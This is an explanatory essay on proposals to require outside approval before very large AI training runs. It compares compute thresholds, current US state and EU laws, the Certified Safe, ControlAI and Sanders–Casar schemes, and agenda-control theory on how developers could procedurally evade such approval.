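# Outside approval for very large AI training runs, and how procedure can defeat it

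## What outside approval of a training run means, and what counts as procedural evasion

An outside approval requirement bars an AI developer from starting or continuing a very large training run until a body independent of the company has agreed. Similar rules already apply to drug companies, which need a regulator's consent before selling a new medicine, and to utilities, which need a licence before running a reactor. For AI training, the idea is still a proposal. In the United States, it had reached Congress as a bill by autumn 2026.

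Much of the argument is over whether requiring outside approval would be wise. A narrower question is whether such a rule could be defeated without anyone voting against it. A committee chair can leave the bill off the calendar. Once the rule is law, a developer can plan its computation so that the rule never applies, or an agency can let its deadline pass. Developers have their own procedural complaint, because an approver that never answers stops a run without giving a reason.

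### Training runs, compute and thresholds

An AI model of the kind at issue here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training adjusts the weights by exposing the model to data. According to *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), the weights start as random values with no capabilities, and by the end the program can write software and pass the bar exam. A training run is the computation that trains a model from random weights in this way, or that substantially improves weights already trained.

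Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It measures an amount of work, not a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations if it runs at its rated speed for a week. The research group Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the A100's rated speed, that is a little over 100,000 chip-weeks, or 10,000 chips working for ten or eleven weeks. Real chips run well below their rated speed, so the actual training run needed more chip-weeks than this.

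A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois set one at 10²⁶. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training compute was above the European threshold and about a fifth of the American one. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ by mid-2026, but that analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

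Although the worry is what a model can do, thresholds count operations, mostly because a developer can estimate them before the run starts. The company that rents out the chips can check the estimate, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude stand-in for risk, and would use a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

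Laws and proposals differ on how much of a model's training to count. Developers usually do one long run, called pre-training, and then refine the result with smaller rounds, called fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added around 1 per cent to the computation when they wrote. California and Illinois count fine-tuning as well.

### Four duties that fall short of approval

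Companies currently decide for themselves whether to begin a large training run. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists this among the "go/no-go decisions" from which much of the danger could come. An approval requirement gives someone outside the company a veto over that decision. Notification, published safety plans, audits and release gates can be mistaken for approval, but none of them includes that veto.

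Notification is the lightest form. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Because companies can forecast compute, the notice may well arrive before the run ends. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may reject the argument. The decision determines the model's classification, and therefore whether the provider takes on a set of duties on testing, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The provider can continue the run while it waits for a reply. Any fines come later, and the rules for those proceedings, published on EUR-Lex, let the provider respond to preliminary findings first.

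California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies on safety plans that companies write and publish, and no official has to approve them. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so it applies to developers in the middle of a run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, keep unreleased weights from being stolen, and use outside parties to check their work. They must also publish a report by the day they deploy a new model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the bargain as one in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies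 verify the claims.

Illinois has added an audit requirement for large developers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that neither California nor New York has a comparable audit duty. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before the signature, requires a large developer to hire a third-party evaluator every year from 2028. A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside both the company and the government that tests models or audits developers. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the company may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor then reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, and the company publishes a redacted copy. A bad report could embarrass the company or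 lead to a lawsuit from the attorney general, but it would not delay a training run.

One clause of the Illinois text reads almost like a permit requirement, but a company complies by filing a form. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the text gives the agency no ground for rejecting one. New York has the same requirement, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains, and the state's Department of Financial Services receives the form.

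A release gate does involve a yes or a no, only later, after training and before the developer deploys or publishes the model. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains one: the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. (The bill would also require permission to develop them, which makes it an approval scheme as well.)

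By the time a model reaches a release gate, its weights already exist, so a thief can copy them and the company can use them internally. Smith points out that a rival state could steal a powerful model trained on a badly secured computing cluster, and that a rule about deployment would come too late to prevent this. He also describes a hybrid approach, in which a licence to deploy depends on how safely the developer trained the model. That would give the company a reason to train safely, but it would still decide alone whether to start the run.

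As of December 2026, the EU, California, New York, Illinois and the US federal government do not require approval before training. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sums up the three state laws as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says enforcement starts in January 2027.

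Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) finds no single comprehensive federal AI statute in the US. The government set up a review of new models in June 2026, but it is voluntary and takes place before release, not before training. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 11 November 2026) still describes permission to train as something a bill would create. Other countries, including China, presumably don't require such permission either, but this has not been confirmed.

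### The parts of an approval rule

No statute provides a model, so it helps to break the rule into its parts. A complete rule has eight, and it can fail at any of them.

- The trigger settles which runs need approval. A compute threshold is the obvious candidate. SB 53 has a sensible pair of criteria for any trigger, though it applies them to its own definitions: can a developer tell before training that the law covers it, and can an outsider verify the answer?
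- The application is what the developer must hand over. It might include the planned compute, the security of the data centre and a schedule of tests to run along the way. Somebody also has to decide when an application is complete.
- The approver is the agency, board, court or group of states whose agreement the developer needs. Smith considers the US Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy and a new agency, and he cares less about which of them gets the job than about whether it has technical staff, money, computing resources and above all speed.
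- The standard is what the approver must be satisfied of. Other industries have numbers for this. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to carry that kind of weight, and they would lean on measured capabilities for now. An approver who has to decide before training has no capabilities to measure, and must work from forecasts and from the developer's previous model.
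- The review clock is the period within which the approver must decide. Lawyers say that the clock is tolled when something pauses it, such as a request for more information.
- The silence rule governs what happens if the clock runs out and the approver has not decided. Under deemed approval, no decision counts as a yes. Under deemed refusal it counts as a no.
- Enforcement covers how anyone would discover an unapproved run, and what would follow. The penalties on paper vary enormously. The Illinois text sets $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement, while the Sanders–Casar bill goes up to 20 years in prison.
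- The power to amend decides who can change the other parts later, the threshold above all. In California the Department of Technology recommends new definitions and the legislature decides. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, by Wilkins's account, the head of a new federal department could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology moves.

A refusal must have consequences, called the fallback outcome. The developer might have to drop the project, or it might be free to return the next day with a slightly smaller run. An approver who knows which of these will follow a refusal faces a different choice in each case.

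### A test for procedural evasion

Procedural evasion means escaping a requirement, or stopping its adoption, without a decision on the merits by the body entitled to make that decision. A decision on the merits is about whether a run meets the standard or whether a bill would make good law. The approver makes that decision for a run. For a bill, the full legislature and whoever has to sign it make the decision, so a veto counts as a decision on the merits but a committee's failure to schedule a hearing does not.

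Procedure changed the outcome if the run, or the bill, would have fared differently had the body entitled to decide done so on the merits. The different outcome needn't be the opposite one. A run that goes ahead by default has still avoided tighter security if a proper review would have required it as a condition of approval.

Nobody can observe a decision that wasn't made, so any judgment about what the approver would have decided rests on indirect evidence, such as head counts of legislators, votes on similar bills, or the approver's record with similar applications. Often that evidence will support only a probability.

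Procedural evasion differs from three other ways a requirement can fail. The simplest is open refusal, as when a legislature votes down an approval bill and its supporters know who defeated it. Another is a bad decision, as when an approver examines a dangerous run and wrongly allows it.

Plain lawbreaking is harder to separate from procedural evasion because it can also pass the counterfactual test. A developer that trains above the threshold without applying may well have escaped a refusal. But a developer that uses procedural evasion stays in formal compliance, so a prosecutor has nothing to charge. Small penalties can make the two seem alike. The Illinois fine for a missing disclosure statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue that makes a developer "large". If an approval rule had a fine on that scale, developers could treat it as a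 fee for training without approval. A company that did so would still be breaking the law, and the flaw would lie in enforcement.

Ordinary persuasion covers lobbying, advertising, expert testimony and other attempts to change how members vote. It may be lopsided or misleading, but the members still decide by voting. A lobbyist who convinces 51 senators that a bill is a mistake has won on the merits. A lobbyist who instead convinces one committee chair never to bring the bill up is using gatekeeping, the form of agenda control that keeps a proposal from being decided at all. Whether this amounts to procedural evasion depends on how the 51 senators would have voted.

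### Three hard cases

The first case is a bill that dies in committee but lacked the votes to pass anyway, which the test does not count as procedural evasion. The Sanders–Casar bill is close to an example. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it is still in committee after its introduction in September 2026, and bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January. The bill would almost certainly have lost a floor vote. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, and President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight.

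That verdict may not hold in 2027, though. The November elections produced an incoming Democratic majority, and Wilkins reports that the bill was gaining support, with the moderates' position unknown. If its sponsors bring it back in 2027 and it sits in committee again, the lack of a vote could conceal a majority in favour. The head count may also be unreliable, because members who expect never to vote on a bill have little reason to decide what they think of it, or to say so. Their positions in a real vote might have been different.

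Suppose approval is required at 10²⁶ operations and a developer stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵. This isn't evasion, even though the approver never sees the run and might have refused it, because the legislature set the threshold and gave the approver no authority over smaller runs. Heim and Koessler add that, with the same methods, less compute generally means a less capable and so less risky model. A company that shrinks its run to stay under the threshold therefore does some of what the rule was meant to achieve.

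Staying below the threshold is compliance, provided that the run really is below it. Under California's and Illinois's counting rules, a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ for fine-tuning has reached 1.01 × 10²⁶ and crossed the threshold. If the developer arranged for the fine-tuning to be counted separately, that would be evasion, because it would deprive the approver of a decision that belonged to it. Better methods that get more capability from the same compute are a separate issue. They can leave the threshold in the wrong place, but correcting it is the job of whoever has the power to amend it.

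The last case is an agency that is slow because it is understaffed. Such a shortage is realistic, since Smith notes that expertise in machine learning is mostly in companies and universities and is lacking in the federal government. The effect of the delay depends on the silence rule. Under deemed approval, every application the staff can't reach is approved, including those that a proper review would have refused. Those runs go ahead when a decision would have stopped them, so they meet the test for procedural evasion even if nobody intended it.

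Under deemed refusal, the same shortage harms developers, who lose runs that the agency would have approved. This could happen to a whole industry at once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their own bill, describes a pause on advanced development until a new regulator is running and has set up its rules and review processes. If the regulator took five years to do this, the pause would last five years, even though no one had chosen that length.

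Motive is therefore not part of the test, even though the word "evasion" suggests intent. From outside, an agency that is short of staff by accident looks much like one that someone has deliberately underfunded, and in both cases training runs go ahead without review. Intent still matters for deciding who is to blame, and whether a bigger budget would fix the problem or just give an opponent something else to cut.

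## The approval schemes that have been proposed

In February 2023, OpenAI wrote that at some point it might be important to get independent review before starting to train future systems. It did not say who would do the review or whether a bad one would stop the run. *Certified Safe* (2024), the most detailed paper on the idea so far, describes what followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing with risk assessments before deployment, which comes after training. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that also called for licences, on condition that developers test their models, manage risks and report incidents.

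*Certified Safe*, the Sanders–Casar bill and a licensing plan from the campaign group ControlAI come much closer to worked-out rules than the testimony or the framework did. All three would cover training as well as release.

### A permit to train, modelled on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* borrows its procedure from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each new type of aircraft. The paper describes an equivalent for AI, a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. A developer would need the agency's approval to move from each phase to the next: planning, preparation for training, training, safety testing and monitoring after release.

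After talking informally with the agency, the developer reports at the end of planning how much compute it intends to use, counting both pre-training and fine-tuning. The full process applies if the total exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The paper took that threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which used it only for reporting.

The agency may extend the rule to a run that falls slightly short of the threshold, or to a smaller one with a new architecture or unusual projected capabilities. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations would not need permission under a fixed threshold, but might under this scheme. This closes off an easy way to avoid review, but a developer just below the threshold can no longer work out for itself whether the rule applies.

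Once a project is in the process, the agency decides whether it is big enough to need a Board of its own, and most would be. Independent machine-learning experts sit on the Board with the agency's senior inspectors and officials, and they can call in consultants. The developer then submits a Training Authorization Application, which has five parts:

- A full specification of the model, including its architecture, its training data and how the developer plans to deploy it. The developer marks whatever it considers proprietary.
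- A timeline with the exact number of operations, divided among pre-training and the later stages.
- Predictions of how the model will perform at a series of checkpoints, which are intermediate versions saved during training. Each prediction has a tolerance range.
- Safety measures, including frequent tests at those checkpoints. The protections must be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the one the developer expects.
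- Security for the data centres and for anything else that gives access to the weights, such as staff credentials. A model that looks more valuable to a thief needs a better-defended site.

The agency examines the predictions most closely because they determine how much safety and security the developer has to provide. Developers make them with scaling laws, which are curves, fitted to data from earlier models, that relate compute and data to performance. The agency checks whether the argument behind each prediction is reasonable, and the application will probably fail if the agency can't verify this. If the agency is satisfied with the predictions and the protections, it issues a Training Authorization that lists the approved timeline, compute and data centres. The developer then notifies the agency and starts training.

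Approval remains conditional during the run. Suppose a developer predicted that, a third of the way through training, its model would solve 40 to 50 per cent of a hard coding test, and the model solves 70 per cent (the numbers are invented). The developer has to revise its later predictions and either show that the surprise is harmless or tighten security. The Board can halt the run if it would probably not have authorized it on the revised predictions.

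This gives the developer a reason to forecast honestly. It pays for protections it doesn't need if its forecast is too high, and risks having an expensive run halted partway through if the forecast is too low. The agency has nothing to test before training, and the checkpoints partly solve this problem by supplying evidence while it can still act. Some capabilities may appear abruptly between checkpoints, though, and *Certified Safe* concedes that the forecasting methods won't necessarily catch them.

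The developer needs a separate approval to release the model. While the model trains, the agency and the developer draw up a list of safety requirements and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one. The developer runs the experiments when training ends, and the agency repeats a sample of them with full access to the model. Drawing up the plan during training saves time compared with drug development, where each phase of trials waits for its own review, which can last up to 30 days.

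The procedure sets no deadline for the agency to review the training application. The agency and the developer negotiate a project timeline, but the warning about missed deadlines is addressed to the developer, whose final certification may be delayed if it falls behind. The procedure also has no rule for what happens if the agency doesn't respond. Since the developer can't move to the next phase without approval, a lack of response has the same effect as a refusal until the agency decides.

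*Certified Safe* sets no deadline for the agency's decision, which departs from one of the paper's own models. The 1938 law that required American drug companies to submit evidence of safety gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to refuse a drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962. The paper presents the original 60 days as one of the law's weaknesses. Without a deadline, an overworked agency can't lose its chance to refuse an application because time ran out, but a developer has no missed deadline to cite when it complains that an answer is late.

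Enforcement depends on inspections, fines, and suspension or withdrawal of the model's certificate. A company could avoid the process entirely by lying about how much compute it planned to use. According to the paper, training at this scale would be hard to hide because it costs so much (over $100 million for the most capable models in 2024). The paper treats what a company does with a model once it has one as the greater concern, and the first problem it lists is unsanctioned deployment, for instance inside the company itself.

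*Certified Safe* also suggests that an early version of the regime might require approval only before release, with approval before training added once models become more attractive to thieves. A legislature that followed this advice would postpone outside approval of training runs. Adding it later would require a new decision, which opponents would have a second chance to block.

### ControlAI's licences

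ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, only a few pages long, sets the training threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 would have needed a licence, by Epoch's estimate of its training compute. Applicants would submit a detailed plan for managing the risks of developing and deploying their model, including procedures for shutting it down.

The approver would be the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2023, which a statute would rename and make an independent regulator. Like the Securities and Exchange Commission, it would have several commissioners with staggered terms. The President would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. A separate board of experts would set the thresholds and could order dangerous models to be shut down.

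ControlAI would also require cloud providers and data centres to hold a compute licence if their machines can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and identify their customers. About 320 A100 chips reach that speed in theory. A site of that size would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the licence covers many data centres that are too small to host a covered run alone. Licensing them would make it harder to spread one run over several small sites, since each site's operator would have to identify the customer.

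A third licence would cover developers who build applications on a licensed model. They would declare the application's purpose and sector, and approval would be automatic if the application is substantially similar to one already licensed and adds no significant capability. This automatic approval depends on similarity, which someone still has to judge, whereas deemed approval follows from a missed deadline.

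The training licence has no such shortcut, no deadline for review, and no rule for what happens if the regulator doesn't respond. The closest provision is ControlAI's suggestion that fees from developers could fund the regulator, partly "to ensure prompt regulatory action". The plan also leaves open the more basic question of whether a licence covers a single run or a company. If one licence covered everything a company trained, the regulator could veto who may train large models but not each run, and its only power over a licensed company would be to order a shutdown.

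Some rules would apply regardless of how much compute a run used. Developers could not build systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or that improve other AI systems, and they would have to make a robust safety case for any system whose capabilities raise concern. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. These rules would cover small runs that produce dangerous models, but they would also require judging a model before it exists, a difficulty that a compute threshold avoids.

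### Does drug-style approval fit AI?

*Certified Safe* argues that the safety record of older regulators is a reason to copy them, and notes that American commercial aviation had only two fatalities between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that the method behind such records would work for AI if regulators applied it simplistically. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.

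The proposed schemes define approval more strictly than the word "licence" suggests. In approval regulation, the regulator makes a firm test its product before going further, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Firms test carefully because they need the regulator's consent, and their tests give the regulator grounds for its decision.

The threat of refusal also applies to a company's later products. A drug company makes most of its profit from new products, so it soon has to apply again, and a good reputation with the regulator improves its chances and shortens the wait. AI developers would be in much the same position because, according to *Certified Safe*, they release a new generation of models every year or two.

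Carpenter and Ezell then list the assumptions behind the FDA's system. The FDA regulates a well-defined product, the molecule, and knows which firms are developing one. Established tests can measure most of what might go wrong. The standard example is liver damage, which has a large body of research and statistics behind it. The regulator can see that testing has happened, and a firm would struggle to sell a secret drug, partly because insurers pay only for recognised products. There are also few enough firms for the regulator to oversee.

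They argue that frontier AI fits this picture badly in four ways. The regulated product is hard to define. The harms are subject to Knightian uncertainty, meaning nobody can put reliable probabilities on them. The risks may spread beyond the people who use the product. And the work of building and using a model is split among many organisations.

The proposals answer each of these, though the answers vary in quality. *Certified Safe* defines the product as the model itself, leaving out whatever others build on it. That definition is clear enough when the developer applies, but a model, unlike a drug molecule, often changes after approval. Under the scheme, a developer that fine-tunes its model during the safety tests must repeat a large share of them. If it fine-tunes the model after release to fix a safety problem, it notifies the agency and may have to repeat some of the tests.

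ControlAI's additional licences for cloud providers and application developers directly address the problem of distributed work, though they would give the regulator many more applications to process. Transmissible risk is a reason to act early, because a regulator can't recall stolen model weights the way it can recall a batch of pills.

The uncertainty about harms is the hardest to answer. *Certified Safe*, citing Carpenter and Ezell, admits that regulators would struggle to write a complete list of safety requirements. Aviation rules can be extremely specific, such as the requirement that emergency lights work for at least ten minutes after a landing. When the standard rules don't cover a design, the FAA adds special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. *Certified Safe* proposes the same for AI, with the agency starting from broad principles and adding precise rules as it learns. But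 an AI regulator would begin with few settled rules, while the FAA adds its conditions to a large body of settled rules about a machine that engineers understand. The paper itself also warns that very specific requirements can create an illusion of safety.

These doubts about approval in general don't all carry the same weight before training as before release. A planned run is easier to define than a finished product, since it has a budget of operations, a location and a start date. Fewer organisations are involved at that point, and no weights exist that could spread. But uncertainty is also greatest then, and a decision made before any testing scarcely counts as approval regulation under Carpenter and Ezell's definition. *Certified Safe* partly meets the definition by treating the run as a series of experiments with a power to stop it, so a training approval scheme without checkpoints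 would lack the best answer to this objection.

For now, the small number of developers favours approval. *Certified Safe* expected few applications because no model had passed 10²⁶ operations when the paper was published, but it warned that their number could become unmanageable. The projection cited above, of more than 200 such models by 2030, suggests how quickly that could happen. Convening a Board for nearly every project would then be a large undertaking, and with no deadline for reviews, a shortage of reviewers would leave developers waiting.

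### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) goes further than either of these plans. It would permanently prohibit some systems and pause the development of other advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written its rules. During the pause, developers could not apply for approval of any advanced run.

Press accounts differ on what comes afterwards. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules under which companies submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The Los Angeles Times mentions only approval before deployment. According to Tom's Guide, companies would need government authorization to develop or distribute advanced models, and then further approval to deploy them. Wilkins also describes permission to train.

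The sponsors' summary fits all of these accounts, because it refers only to "clear rules and model review processes" for safe development and deployment. If a company only has to file a plan, it could start training the next day, much as an Illinois developer can once its disclosure statement is on file, and the bill would contain a pause followed by a release gate. If the department can reject the plan, the bill requires outside approval.

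The second reading seems more likely. Two accounts explicitly mention permission, and a duty to submit plans is consistent with a power to reject them. But this depends on whether the operative clause forbids development without the department's consent or lets the department decide in its rules whether to require consent. If the requirement is only in the rules, a later administration could remove the training approval without going back to Congress.

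The permanent bans are based on capability. Roll Call reports that they cover superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Nobody can test for these capabilities before training, so they could not trigger an application. They give the department a reason to intervene once a model shows them, and Tom's Guide reports that it could order a system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

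The sponsors changed the central definition during September. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. In the announcement of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they defined it as a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only matches human performance would have met the first definition but might not meet the second. Both versions separately cover systems that could disempower humanity.

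According to the sponsors' summary, the bill's penalties would apply to anyone who tries to "violate or circumvent" its pauses and prohibitions. That could give a prosecutor a case against a developer who splits up a run to hide it, if a court treated the splitting as circumvention rather than ordinary planning. Individuals could go to prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Tom's Guide reports that a company could lose its authorization to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets.

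### Bills aimed at release, and where to put the approver

Hawley and Blumenthal asked for licences in 2023, but their later bill, S. 2938, does not create any. According to Congress Docket's summary, the bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which the Secretary of Energy could replace with another definition only if Congress agreed. The Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme for models above the threshold. Under the text introduced in the U.S. Senate, developers' duties include handing over detailed information about training and architecture, and nobody may deploy an advanced system without complying.

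The bill can therefore delay a release, but it can't stop a training run. Even its power to delay release is limited, because the prohibition depends on whether the developer has complied, not on how the model performed. A company that cooperated fully and got alarming results could still release the model without breaking this prohibition. The fine of at least $1 million a day gives companies good reason to cooperate. Over a year it comes to at least $365 million, a thousand times the Illinois penalty for a missing disclosure statement.

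The proposals also differ on where to put the approver. An earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 5616 of 2024 (*To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*), would have created a new office in the Department of Commerce. ControlAI prefers an agency outside Commerce, though it accepts that Congress might leave the institute where it is. *Certified Safe* uses the Department of Energy as its example and treats the choice as unimportant.

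Whether the approver is an existing department or a new one affects how soon it can start work. S. 2938 gives an existing department 90 days to set up its programme. Under Sanders and Casar's proposal, the government would have to build a cabinet department first, and the pause would last until that department is ready.

The table compares the three schemes that reach training with the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

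| | *Certified Safe* | ControlAI | Sanders–Casar bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations, with discretion to include smaller runs | 10²⁵ operations | "Advanced" AI for the pause and later rules; capabilities for the permanent bans | 10²⁶ operations |
| Approver | Federal AI Administration, with a Board for most projects | Independent commission | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | None; Department of Energy evaluates |
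| Standard | Verified predictions, with safety and security to match | Adequate plan for managing risks, including shutdown | Rules that the department has yet to write | Developer has met its duties under the bill |
| Review clock for training | None | None | None in the sponsors' summary | No approval to time |
| Effect of silence | No training | No licence, so no training | Pause continues until the rules exist; unclear afterwards | None on training |
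| Enforcement | Inspections, fines, loss of certificate | Shutdown orders; licensing of data centres | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorization to operate | At least $1 million a day |
| Can it stop a run? | Yes, before or during training | Yes, though perhaps only by company | Yes during the pause; probably afterwards | No |
| Can it stop a release? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer fails to comply |

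## Agenda control: how the party that frames the question shapes the answer

Agenda control is the power to choose which questions a body decides, when, in what order and in what form. An approver that can only answer yes or no depends on someone else to write the question. In *Certified Safe*, the developer writes it by submitting an application. Political scientists developed most of the theory by studying school budgets, congressional committees and a flying club. They found that whoever controls the agenda can often get more than the deciding body wants to give, without persuading anyone.

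### The take-it-or-leave-it offer

Suppose a town has to choose one number, such as its school budget. Each voter has a favourite figure and likes other figures less the further they are from it. The middle voter's favourite then beats any other figure in a head-to-head vote, so two candidates competing for office would both end up offering it.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) pointed out that this result relies on competition between proposals. Many American school districts had no such competition, because officials put a single budget to the voters, who could pass or reject it but could not propose a different amount.

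If voters rejected the proposed budget, the law set a fallback, such as last year's spending or no spending at all. Voters therefore compared the proposal with the fallback rather than with their favourite budget. Officials who wanted to spend as much as possible could ask for the largest budget that half the voters still preferred to the fallback, instead of the median voter's favourite. They could ask for more when the fallback looked worse to voters.

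The same logic applies to a training run. Suppose a developer wants a run of size 10, in arbitrary units, and the approver would prefer one of size 4. The approver wants some run rather than none, perhaps because it values the research the model would make possible. It dislikes deviations from 4 equally in both directions, so having no run is as bad for it as a run of size 8.

If refusal means no run, the approver accepts anything up to 8, so the developer asks for 8 and gets twice the approver's ideal of 4. If the developer already has permission for a run of 3 and can fall back on it, refusal leaves the approver only one unit from its ideal, so it won't accept more than 5. If nobody can enforce a refusal and the developer would proceed at 10 anyway, the developer gets 10. If the approver may amend the proposal, it changes the 10 to 4 and approves that. The developer accepts because it prefers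 a run of 4 to none.

| What follows a refusal | Approver's distance from its ideal if it refuses | Run that results |
|---|---|---|
| No run | 4 | 8 |
| An already permitted run of 3 | 1 | 5 |
| A run of 4, the approver's ideal | 0 | 4 |
| The developer proceeds at 10 | 6 | 10 |
| No run, but the approver may amend the proposal | 4 | 4 |

For any fallback q between 0 and 4, the largest run the approver accepts is 8 − q, so raising the fallback toward 4 hurts the developer. When the fallback is above 4, the approver won't accept anything larger and the developer won't propose anything smaller, so the fallback is the outcome. Romer and Rosenthal proved an equivalent result for a whole electorate.

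A severe fallback can therefore increase the proposer's power. In the example, "no run without approval" leads to a run of 8, while a seemingly looser rule that lets the developer do a run of 3 without asking leads to a run of 5. Romer and Rosenthal similarly concluded that voters could be better off if officials could levy some tax without a vote, because officials could then no longer threaten them with zero spending.

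They applied the point to a reform then before Congress that would have made federal programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. The reform was meant to cut waste, but they argued that if most legislators would hate to lose a programme, the threat of a zero budget could help the agency that wrote the request.

All of this depends on the approver disliking the fallback. An approver that most prefers no run will reject every proposal, and the strict rule works as intended. The power to amend also removes the proposer's advantage only if a refusal is binding. A developer that can proceed at 10 whatever the approver says can ignore an amendment to 4 as easily as a refusal. The run of 10 in the table comes from weak enforcement, and better control of the agenda would not prevent it.

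### What happened in the school budget votes

Oregon was a good place to test this. The state let each school district spend a certain amount without asking voters, based on its 1916 spending and growing by 6 per cent a year. Anything more needed a vote. The amount a district could spend if voters said no therefore varied widely and was often zero, and current officials had no control over it. If proposals faced real competition, these differences should not have affected spending.

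Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analysed 111 Oregon school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. They estimated that officials had a stronger threat where voters believed that rejecting the budget would leave less than about $211 per pupil, too little to keep the schools open. Districts just below that line proposed about 14 per cent more spending than districts just above it, after allowing for differences in income, tax and family size. Some districts that failed to pass a budget had closed their schools for months, so the threat was real.

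A later change in the law provides better evidence, because it altered the fallback within the same state. From 1987 to 1990, an Oregon district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as many dollars as it had the year before. According to Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat. In the example's terms, this moved the fallback from 0 to something like 3.

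Not every official exploited the position. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York State and found that large ones behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed budgets closer to what the middle voter wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* reports that large Oregon districts also used low fallback budgets and implied threats of closure between 1981 and 1986 to win more spending than voters wanted. A frontier AI company presumably resembles the large districts, since it has a professional staff and a strong interest in getting approval.

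Some laboratory evidence supports this as well. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, had committees decide under simple majority rule and under a closed rule, which bars amendments. Under both rules, the committees' choices were fairly close to what theory predicts, an option that no group able to overturn it would want to overturn.

### Does a developer applying for approval hold this power?

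The argument that it does has six premises:

1. Only the developer can propose the run, and it decides what the proposal contains.
2. The approver can accept or refuse the proposal but can't change it.
3. The approver would rather accept a larger run than it wants than live with the fallback.
4. The developer chooses when to apply.
5. The developer knows what the approver will accept, and controls what the approver learns about the run.
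6. A refusal is final, so there is only one round.

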